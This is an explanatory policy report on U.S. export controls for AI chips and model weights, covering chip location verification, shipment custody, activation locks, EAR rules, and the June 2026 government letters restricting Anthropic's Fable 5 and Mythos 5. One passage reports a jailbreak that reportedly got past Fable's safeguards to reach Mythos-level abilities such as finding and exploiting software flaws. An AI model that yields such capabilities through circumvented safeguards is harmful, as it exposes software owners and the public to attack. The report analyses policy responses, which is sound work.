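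By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said that the act and two related bills had changed little. She describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so even after enactment much would depend on what Commerce chose.

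### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but put nothing in writing. NVIDIA's decision to require tracking software from its customers is better evidence that tracking is feasible. It is still fair to call the method's resistance to deception untested.

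NVIDIA has also argued that chips should contain no backdoors or kill switches. Critics compare location verification to the Clipper chip, a 1990s U.S. government design that would have let officials read encrypted messages. The comparison is weak for a timed reply, which contains no customer data and gives nobody control over the chip. Still, any software that handles messages from outside can have flaws, and a flaw in every NVIDIA server would attract hackers. Publishing the code and letting outsiders try to break it would reduce that risk.

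The fear of kill switches has some basis because IAPS and *Location Verification for AI Chips* both discuss disabling or slowing chips that fail a check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says the bill forbids such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" them. A foreign buyer worried about a later government would have reason to want an outright ban on these features.

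If foreign buyers believe that Washington can watch or stop their machines, some may buy from Huawei instead, even though its chips are less capable. Supporters reply that location checks could open markets, because the United States might sell more freely to a country such as Malaysia if it could see that the chips stayed there. Buyers would get a good deal if Washington relaxed its licensing in return, but the bill's supporters can't guarantee that.

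China has already objected to location tracking in chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met with NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Beijing could discourage purchases of chips that carry tracking software, which would hurt NVIDIA's lawful sales. It has much less influence over a data centre in Malaysia, where the software would do most to prevent smuggling.

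Location checks would be less useful for chips that the United States allows into China. A method with an error of 100 km can't distinguish an approved data centre from a military laboratory in the same city. BIS would need inspections to find out which building the chips were in, and usage records to find out what they were being used for.

Evasion is the most serious technical objection. A government with skilled engineers and physical access to the chips might copy keys or interfere with landmarks, and no published test rules that out. A reseller who moves a few servers at a time is less likely to have those skills. IAPS argues that a central chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-government groups. That seems plausible, because a smuggler would have to fake convincing replies from thousands of chips, day after day, and inspectors could visit the address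 where the chips were supposed to be.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the first claim. The second is harder to rebut, because every chip in a data centre could reply on time from the correct building while the operator rented all of them to a prohibited customer.

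## Keeping custody while the hardware is switched off

A crated server can't respond to a verification challenge, so from the time it leaves the factory until someone first plugs it in, officials depend on papers, seals and the people who handle the crate. The study by Avellar and Grunewald, which IAPS published in August 2026, rates ten ways of checking exported chips and their buyers. The last column of the table below is inferred from how each method works and isn't part of the study.

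| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Usable before first power-on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Relatively established | Yes |
| On-site inspections | High | Established | Yes, in a warehouse |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Yes, in a warehouse |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively established | Yes, in a warehouse |
| Random return requests | High | Novel | Yes, but someone must open the crate |
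| Timed location replies | High | Novel | No |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Established | Yes, for the buyer only |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Relatively established | Yes, for the buyer only |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Relatively established | Yes, for the buyer only |
| Audits of computing power sold | Medium | Novel | No |

The effectiveness rating covers three kinds of opponent: a state-linked buyer, a company hiding behind intermediaries, and a broker set up to resell chips. "High" means that all three would find the method hard to evade, and "low" means that one opponent with moderate resources could defeat it. Two experts assigned the ratings by judgement, without testing the methods, so "high" can't be converted into a probability of detection. The list of opponents also leaves out dishonest employees of the seller, who allegedly caused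 much of the harm in the Super Micro case.

### Papers, visits, cameras and returns

An auditor checks documents by picking chips at random and tracing each one from the manufacturer to its final building through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and the recipient's intake records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities use a similar method. Avellar and Grunewald think software could do much of the reading, but tracing every chip would be unworkable because so many small resellers in different countries handle them. They would use the method mainly to confirm that U.S. companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers. This would not cover resales like the one in the Taiwanese case.

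Even so, shipping documents can reveal a custody gap. In the Kuala Lumpur example, an auditor who compared the warehouse's release note with the next waybill would notice the nine missing days. Forging a set of documents with consistent dates is also harder than forging a single document.

Site visits take so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. They rate visits highly despite the replicas in the Super Micro case, and recommend precautions against a repeat. Inspectors would check the company's representatives against names it had submitted in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They would also examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

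Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Fixed cameras can film each other, so anyone who covers one appears on another, and a certificate inside each camera lets the auditor confirm which device sent the picture. For a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald note that the cameras the IAEA uses aren't commercially available. They found an off-the-shelf model that seemed suitable, but couldn't confirm that it stamps its footage with a time and place.

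Fixed cameras should work better in a warehouse than in a data centre, because a stored crate shouldn't move. Nuclear inspectors can also surround a guarded object with a curtain of laser beams, which would still work if someone faked the video feed. The same equipment could guard a pallet of servers for months.

Return requests are the only highly rated method that requires neither an inspector to visit nor electricity at the site. The owner would have to send the chip through an established courier such as DHL or FedEx, which makes it harder to ship from an unapproved place. A smuggler would still have time within the 24 to 48 hour limit to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Bangkok and hand it to the courier there. But the smuggler would first have to persuade the chip's new owner to take a working server apart, and would have to do this for every chip on the list.

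The embassies and trade offices that received the chips would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the scheme at first to a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. If a server is still in its crate, requesting one chip would destroy useful evidence, because someone would have to break the seal. BIS should instead ask for the whole crate or send an auditor to it.

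### A register of serial numbers

BIS can't pick chips at random without a list of them, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version that would register every high-performance chip at manufacture and record its transfers, location and declared purpose, with possible links to customs databases. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea of a register to a 2023 proposal to make companies report whenever they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Manufacturers keep serial numbers for their own purposes, but a shared official register is still only a proposal.

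A register that begins at export would miss chips that a factory made off the books. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sending inspectors to chip factories to look for unregistered production, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document the storage and transfer of components even earlier. Those measures suit a treaty whose members might build chips in secret. The smugglers in the court cases allegedly bought ordinary products from known sellers, so registering each chip when the builder mounts it in a server would be enough for export controls.

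The register also has to record when a chip is retired. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a maker of test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the security secrets from a retired chip could theoretically use them to give another chip a false identity. If the register marked the first chip as retired, a reply using its identity would raise an alarm.

Someone would then have to check the entries against the physical chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes random visits to confirm that the registered owner still has the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that auditors needn't look at every chip or seller, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many chips. That is convincing if the aim is to find one large hidden cluster, but a reseller who diverts eight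 servers a year would probably escape a sparse random audit.

Foreign resales are the hardest entries to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a complete register would need help from re-exporters and foreign governments, and that some won't give it.

### Handovers, seals and trackers

Both parties to a handover should sign the same entry, which lists the crate's number, the time and the place. If only the sender signed, it could name a recipient that never received the crate. Until the recipient signs, the sender should remain the recorded holder, much as a nuclear exporter stays responsible until the agreed handover point. Carriers already scan crates and collect signatures, but each keeps its own records. A system for chips would add a single record that every holder must sign.

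A numbered seal shows whether anyone has opened the crate since the builder closed it. The recipient needs to get the seal's number and a photograph of it directly from the builder, because a thief who replaces the seal can also replace the papers on the crate. Seals are cheap and standard in freight. They give no evidence about what the builder packed, and they are useless if the recipient cuts them off without checking them first.

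Freight companies also use battery-powered trackers that report their position, and some detect light when a crate is opened. These can reveal a diversion within hours, whereas someone has to inspect a seal to find out whether it was broken. But a thief can take the server and leave behind a tracker fixed to the crate. Hiding the tracker inside the server would help, though the data centre would then want someone to remove it on arrival, since few operators would accept an unexplained radio in their machines.

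Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track sensitive international shipments backed the Chip Security Act in June. These companies could gain customers from the law, so their support is weak evidence that tracking would stop smugglers.

### Comparing the machine with its factory record

A platform certificate is a list of a server's parts that the builder signs at the factory. When the server arrives, software reads the identities of the parts present and compares them with the list. Some manufacturers already offer this for ordinary business servers, mainly so customers can detect counterfeit or altered parts.

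For export controls, the main use of comparing a server's parts with its certificate would be to catch partial theft. If someone removes two of the eight AI chips in Kuala Lumpur, the server may still start and the label on its case will still be correct, but the comparison would show six chips where the certificate lists eight. An honest repair would also cause a mismatch, so the builder would have to issue a new certificate whenever it replaced a part. The chips themselves should sign the reply, because a thief could alter the software that reads the list.

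Infineon sells a related check for its own chips. A factory key protects the chip on its way to the equipment maker, which must then get a token online before it can take control of the chip's security and load its own keys. An "entrance exam" then searches the chip's permanent memory for anything that shouldn't be there. The check confirms that the chip is genuine and unaltered, but not which country it is in. It is also good evidence that companies will accept an online step on delivery.

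### Locks that wait for activation

Locked chips would leave the factory able to do little more than prove their identity. At the data centre, the operator would connect the server to an activation service. The service would look up the chips in the register, compare the parts with the platform certificate and time the replies to check that the server was in the right country. It would then send a signed permission that only those chips would accept.

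Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus described to Semiconductor Engineering a variant in which the chip measures its distance from trusted servers as it starts up. He said the servers must prove their identity because the owner of a private data centre could otherwise impersonate them and make the chip accept a false location.

A lock is the only measure here that makes a stolen server less useful. Seals and scans can show the builder that a crate went to Shenzhen, but the servers inside will still work. Locked chips would be worth much less to a smuggler unless he could break the lock. CNAS noted in 2024 that some firms already sell operating licences that allow certain chip features to be turned off remotely. Locking an entire AI chip until it reaches an approved building is still a proposal.

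CNAS also describes a stricter design, offline licensing, in which the licence expires after a set amount of work and the chip then slows down or stops. Smugglers who removed a server after activation would eventually need a new licence, but honest customers would also depend on someone else's continued permission to run their machines. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress warned in Semiconductor Engineering that a body able to shut down chips might do so unilaterally, or that an outsider might gain the same power. A one-time activation lock avoids most of that danger but gives no protection once the chip is unlocked.

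Washington may have trouble requiring either kind through the Chip Security Act. The bill's clause on kill switches, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also covers mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and an activation lock limits a chip's functionality until it is unlocked. Manufacturers could still add a lock voluntarily if they got something in return. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Burga, would let companies export more chips without a licence if the chips had approved security features. The November rule removed the licence exception Burga wanted to amend, but BIS could apply the same principle when it reviews licences for Thailand or Malaysia.

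Burga would also require that breaking the protection take time or money in proportion to the number of chips. This is a sensible test for any lock, because a laboratory in China that needed a week for each chip would have serious trouble unlocking 10,000 of them, but could unlock them all at once if one stolen key worked on every chip.

### One shipment in February 2027

Suppose the builder in California sells a server to the data centre in Bangkok under a licence that requires all of these measures. Much of this would use existing services, because builders already record serial numbers and freight companies already supply seals, scans and trackers. Timed replies exist in an H100 prototype and in NVIDIA's own software. The shared register and the lock would be new.

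The server will pass through Kuala Lumpur on 7 February, so the Malaysian authorities need notice by 8 January.

| Date | Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Builder registers the server and its eight chips | A serial number that already belongs to another server | A false buyer |
| 3 February | Auditor watches the packing and seals the crate | The wrong goods in the crate | Anything that happens later |
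| 5 February | Airline scans the crate at departure | A crate that never reached the airport | A swap that leaves the crate looking intact |
| 7 February | Warehouse in Kuala Lumpur scans it and checks the seal | Rerouting or opening on the first leg | A well-copied seal |
| 9 February | Data centre and auditor sign for it in Bangkok | A missing crate or damaged seal | A convincing replica, if nobody switches it on |
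| By 23 February | Operator activates the server | A replica, a missing chip or the wrong country | Removal or a forbidden customer afterwards |
| 24 February | Alarm if activation hasn't happened | A server still unaccounted for | The reason for the delay |

If the warehouse gives the crate to the wrong truck on 8 February, the builder should know by the morning of the 10th, because nobody will have signed for it in Bangkok. If the activation deadline were the only check, the builder would learn of the theft on 24 February, 16 days later. A prepared smuggler who needs 14 days would already have the server in place, although the lock might keep him from using it.

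A more careful thief puts a replica of the right weight in the crate and copies the seal. Every scan then arrives on time, but the replica can't sign anything when the operator switches it on. The scans would do little to narrow the investigation, since the swap could have happened at any stop. A tracker inside the server would help more, if the thief didn't find it.

The same arrangement offers almost no protection if the data centre's operator is part of the scheme. The operator can accept the crate, activate the server on 12 February and unplug it on the 13th, and the licence file would still show a successful delivery. The 2,400 chips that a smuggler reportedly installed in Malaysia to deceive inspectors would have passed every step in the table. BIS would need the daily location checks from activation onward.

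### Who should sign

The exporter should attest to the serial numbers and the packing, because it handles the server. It shouldn't confirm the delivery, because it also wants the sale to go through. The carrier usually has less of a stake in who receives the server, but it can attest only to the crate. Customs officers have the power to open a crate, but they may be busy and may not recognise a good replica.

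An independent auditor could be present when the hardware is packed and unpacked. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend creating one, because the number of private auditors could grow with the trade while BIS waits for its budget. BIS already uses private verification for H200-class exports to China, where a laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test the chips. Auditors should also have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS should assign them, because an exporter choosing its own auditor would be tempted to pick one that rarely found problems.

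Auditors would also need better evidence than the company's own documents. Export filings are confidential, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure system that would let BIS share the relevant ones with them.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would instead have let a company headquartered in the United States certify periodically that all its chips were accounted for, if the Commerce Department was satisfied that the company kept continuous and secure control of them. This is reasonable for a large cloud company running its own data centre, because the company has much to lose from a false certificate. It would be a poor model for a distributor, which gives up control of its chips with each sale.

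### Liability after a resale

After an honest sale, the reseller is generally liable for a diversion, even if the reseller is abroad, because U.S. export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can act on its own to impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but a criminal case needs the Department of Justice and, usually, extradition. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule's new data-centre control still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made product, so a reseller can't avoid it by putting them in a locally made server.

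The register would make it easier to prove who had the server last, but it wouldn't make a shell company pay. A supplier could ask unfamiliar buyers for a deposit and return it after activation. A 20% deposit on a $280,000 server would be $56,000. Some smugglers would accept losing the deposit, but it would reduce their profits. An honest buyer would lose only the use of the money for a few weeks.

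Used servers need separate treatment because a lock that opens only once will already have been opened. The new owner could take over the chip's security online, as Infineon's customers do, and the register would record the change, but nothing would force a smuggler to do this. The practical safeguard would be to keep the old owner liable until the new one had registered, which would make skipping the step risky for the seller.

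### When the building isn't ready

Most missed activation deadlines would probably have ordinary causes, such as a late transformer or a flooded server room. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 servers a month and 5% miss the deadline for innocent reasons. That would produce 600 false alarms a year, almost a third of the number of end-use checks BIS made in fiscal year 2025. If the late servers were grouped 20 per building, an inspector would have only 30 buildings to visit. A supplier could settle many of these cases with a phone call and a video walkthrough.

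The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on what it triggers. A hundred servers worth $28 million in total depreciate by about $15,000 a day if they lose value evenly over five years. A fault in the activation service that locked them for a week would cost the owner over $100,000, while asking where the servers are would cost almost nothing. An alarm should lead first to a question, then to a visit if the answer is unconvincing. The customer's next order should be held in the meantime.

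The supplier can also avoid some delays by asking for proof of a working power supply before it ships. The customer in the Super Micro case would have had trouble providing this. If construction falls behind schedule after the servers ship, the operator could apply for a new deadline while keeping the seals intact. An auditor would then choose a few crates, power up those servers in the warehouse just long enough for the chips to sign, and reseal them. The lock could stay closed throughout, because a chip can prove its identity without being ready for work.

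Extensions would still need a firm limit, because a smuggler could rent an unfinished building and blame the electricity company for the delay every month. After a second extension, the supplier could take the servers back to its own warehouse until the site had power. This would inconvenience an honest buyer but would not cancel its purchase.

Operators also keep spare servers that they might not switch on for a year. They could register these as spares, which would exempt them from the activation deadline. Random return requests would work well for spares, since the owner could send one away without interrupting work.

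## When the law treats a model as exported

The export date of model weights can be uncertain, whereas a server leaves the country once, in a crate that customs officers can open. A developer might copy the weights to a computer in Germany, let a foreign engineer open them in California, or keep an encrypted copy abroad for months before giving anyone the key. The EAR treat these acts differently, which determines when the developer needs permission and when an official could usefully check.

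### Sending, showing and unlocking

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), any transmission out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. Uploading a file from California to Frankfurt is enough, even if one company owns both computers and nobody in Frankfurt opens the file. The upload is still an export to Germany if the data passes through another country on the way. Whether the export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient.

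An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken and written exchanges, as well as any inspection that reveals the technology or source code. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled design files in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to China.

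It is less clear whether the deemed-export rule applies to weights. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. Weights fit neither description well because they are a long list of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret by reading. A developer may need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague in California if they count as technology, but only to send them abroad if they count as object code. BIS put weights in the technology group of its control list in January 2025, but that entry no longer exists.

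Encryption can postpone the export. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* excludes sending or storing a file if it meets four conditions:

- The file is unclassified.
- It is encrypted end to end. It must stay unreadable from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, with proper key management, or is at least as effective.
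- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. Data passing through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

Suppose a developer has weights that need a licence for Germany. On 1 February 2027 it encrypts them and stores them with a cloud company in Frankfurt that doesn't have the key. The sender and the recipient may be the same person under this rule, so the developer has not exported anything yet. On 1 March the developer gives the key to a German partner, who opens the file. The developer needs the licence by 1 March, although the file crossed the border in February.

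If the cloud company had held a copy of the key, the exclusion would not have applied and the February upload would have been an export. Someone monitoring the network would have seen the same encrypted traffic in both cases. To tell them apart, an official would need the records of who held the key.

Section 734.19, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024), covers decryption keys. Anyone who hands over a key, knowing that this will release technology or software without a required licence, needs a licence comparable to the one for the file. Releasing software includes releasing object code for this purpose, so the rule would still apply if the weights were called object code. If a thief takes the key without the developer's knowledge, the developer has not broken this provision, but the thief still needs authorisation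 to decrypt the file.

The exclusion covers transport and storage much better than use, because the operator has to decrypt the weights, at least inside the machine, to run the model. The last good time to check is therefore just before the decryption key is sent, which is why some designs withhold the key until the receiving machine's identity has been verified.

Section 734.19 also covers software keys, which let a customer use a program or a piece of hardware. A key needs the same authorisation as the product it unlocks, and if BIS imposes a licence requirement after the product is delivered, keys sent later need a licence too. This could affect chips that stay locked until activation. If the U.S. government blacklisted a buyer after a locked server had lawfully shipped, the seller might need a licence to unlock it. But the rule exempts keys that unlock "dormant functionality", and it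 is unclear whether that includes keys for locked chips. BIS would need to settle this before anyone relied on the rule.

### The control that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the entry applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. If 10,000 H100s each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach that number in about 290 days.

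Officials would have found it hard to tell from the weights alone whether a model crossed the threshold. A file's size depends on the number of weights, not on how long the developer trained them, so two one-terabyte files could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Officials would have needed the developer's training logs or data-centre bills to find out which one required a licence.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination, with a presumption that BIS would deny each application. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a licence exception that allowed exports of weights, subject to conditions, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in allied and partner countries. BIS also extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

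One part of the rule called for a check before the weights existed. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new red flag for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for the U.S. subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The cloud company and the subsidiary are both in the United States, so the handover might not look like an export, but the subsidiary could send the weights to its parent the same day. Training takes months, so the cloud company has far more time to investigate its customer before the weights are ready than after.

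According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS required companies to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but the baseline security obligations for validated data centres would not take effect until 15 January 2026. A foreign site that received weights in the summer of 2025 would have had up to eight months before it had to meet those obligations.

Neither date mattered, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. BIS said the rule burdened companies and had "stifled American innovation", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement was a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General to rule on its legal status.

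BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, after 22 months. It never enforced the entry, so there is no record of refused licences or late inspections from which to judge how well such a control works.

### What remains, and what publication changes

Morrison Foerster mention no replacement for 4E091 in their summary of the November rule. The general rules still apply to unpublished weights, so a developer may need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a prohibited military user, and BIS can inform a company by letter that a particular export needs one. The licensing policy for H200-class chips also restricts who may receive weights trained on those chips in China. But the control list no longer has an entry that restricts sending weights to an ordinary company in, say, Brazil because of how advanced they are.

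Published weights are outside the EAR. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines technology and software as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, and posting them on a public website is enough. A developer can therefore end U.S. export control over its own weights by posting them publicly. During BIS's consultation, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of intentional abuse, but BIS kept the definition.

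Stolen weights are a harder case. Another commenter pointed out that the definition did not appear to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws deal with such cases. The thief could be prosecuted, but that would not recover the copies others had already downloaded. BIS still controls some published encryption software, so it could in principle write a similar exception for weights, but the exception would be very difficult to enforce.

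Publication also affects how long a control on closed weights remains useful. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 U.S. government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap is typical, keeping weights secret protects a lead of months, and a check made a year late would come after the lead had ended. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and an American developer that waited that long would lose about a third of a six-month lead.

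### Three letters in June 2026

The government's first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model came only days after Anthropic, an American AI developer, put the model, Fable 5, on sale to the public. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and fewer customers could use it.

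Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon then told the government it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak could reportedly give users the abilities of Mythos, including finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Two more letters followed.

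| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No change | No licence for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Each relies on an unnamed person close to or familiar with the company, possibly the same one. The start of the 90 minutes is also unclear. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum and frantic calls before the letter arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the arrival time as 5:21 p.m. If the deadline ran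 from then, it expired at 6:51 p.m.

The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fortune reports that the company had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. An IP address may show that a user is in Chicago, and a bank card may show a billing address, but neither shows whether the user is Canadian. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, where Anthropic might not have known who they were.

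Even a good screening system would have left Anthropic exposed. If it had 50 million foreign users and wrongly let through one in a thousand, it would still have given 50,000 people unlicensed access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but on a Friday evening the company had few other ways to be sure of complying.

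A complete shutdown is also much easier to verify than a ban on foreigners alone. Anyone with an account could send a prompt and see that no answer came back. To check a ban on foreigners, BIS would have needed the customers' identity records and a way to test whether they were true.

### A check after release

The episode shows that a late check can still partly work when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Anthropic stopped access within hours. If it had sold copies of the weights to a thousand companies, or published them, those copies would have kept running despite the letter. Users kept the answers they had already received, but the order could stop them from getting more.

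Checking earlier might not have avoided the problem. Anthropic says that the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release, and that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks anyway. No test can cover everything that hundreds of millions of users will try, so governments will sometimes learn something important after release and need a way to respond that does less damage than an 18-day shutdown.

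The public evidence for this response was thin. Anthropic says the government described the jailbreak only verbally and that the technique exposed minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who saw the work also disputed that it was a jailbreak. He mentions a single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. An independent laboratory could have repeated the test and published at least its conclusion.

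The letter of 26 June came closer to a proportionate response, because it let selected organisations use Mythos while talks continued. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion, and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce could have written that letter on the first day if it had had a list of essential users ready, and those users would not have lost access to the model for two weeks.

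The White House handled OpenAI differently, asking the company before release to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Nobody lost a service they already relied on, but OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default. Its objection is reasonable, because a developer cannot prepare to meet an unpublished standard.

Hoefer describes two standards the government could use. The first would control a model only if it gives an adversary something new, in which case Anthropic's point about other models would matter a great deal. The second would control any model with a dangerous ability, on the grounds that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer says the second standard is easier to administer and could cover nearly every leading model. The first seems better suited to an order that withdraws a product already in use, because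 blocking what a user can get elsewhere the same day achieves little.

The letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended export controls on the models. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos no longer needed a licence, but in July it was still limited to approved American institutions, presumably because of Anthropic's own policy or its commitments to the government.

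### Is a reply an export?

When someone abroad sends a prompt to a model in the United States and gets a reply, the model's weights do not leave the country. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything.

The best argument for treating foreign access to a model as an export is practical. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a network doesn't need the weights if it can use the model to write the attack. The law already treats a conversation with a foreign engineer as a possible export when it conveys controlled technology, and a model can convey the same knowledge to far more people.

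The legal objections are still strong. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website. The EAR defines technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter to Anthropic did not name the item. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign person. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act raises the same doubt here as in the dispute over rented chips.

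Another difficulty is that a "release" requires a foreign person to learn the technology or see the source code. Someone who asks Fable to translate a menu learns nothing about its weights. An answer containing controlled technical details might well be an export, just as an email with the same details would be. That is a reason to restrict certain answers or users, but not to require a licence for every prompt. The government's case was probably strongest for foreign Anthropic employees who could open the weights themselves, though even that depends on whether weights are technology.

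Members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law it cited. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Because Commerce has withdrawn the order, the court may never decide whether it was lawful.

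The November rule left the question open. Summaries of it, including Legal 500's of 30 November, describe controls on access to chips and none on access to models. Further orders are still possible, because Commerce can send them privately. The June order never appeared in the Federal Register, and users learned of it because Anthropic announced it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical characteristics that concern it. Developers could then check a model against the list before release.

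## Checking the destination before model weights are unlocked

A developer that stores an encrypted model in Bangkok can keep the key in California until it knows which machine will open the file. Under *attested key release*, the receiving machine sends signed evidence about its hardware and software, and a key server releases the decryption key only if that evidence satisfies the developer's policy. This resembles the activation lock for chips, but mistakes are harder to repair. If a locked server goes to the wrong building, the supplier can refuse to unlock it and may get it back, but once someone has copied readable weights, withholding the key or recovering the machine doesn't remove the copy.

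RAND (2024), a research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs little more than the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Training a leading model had cost roughly $80 million to $200 million.

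Governments can still make a stolen model harder to use. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a cloud company might switch off one copy after a take-down request. The thief would keep the file and could look for another provider.

### From the finished file to the running model

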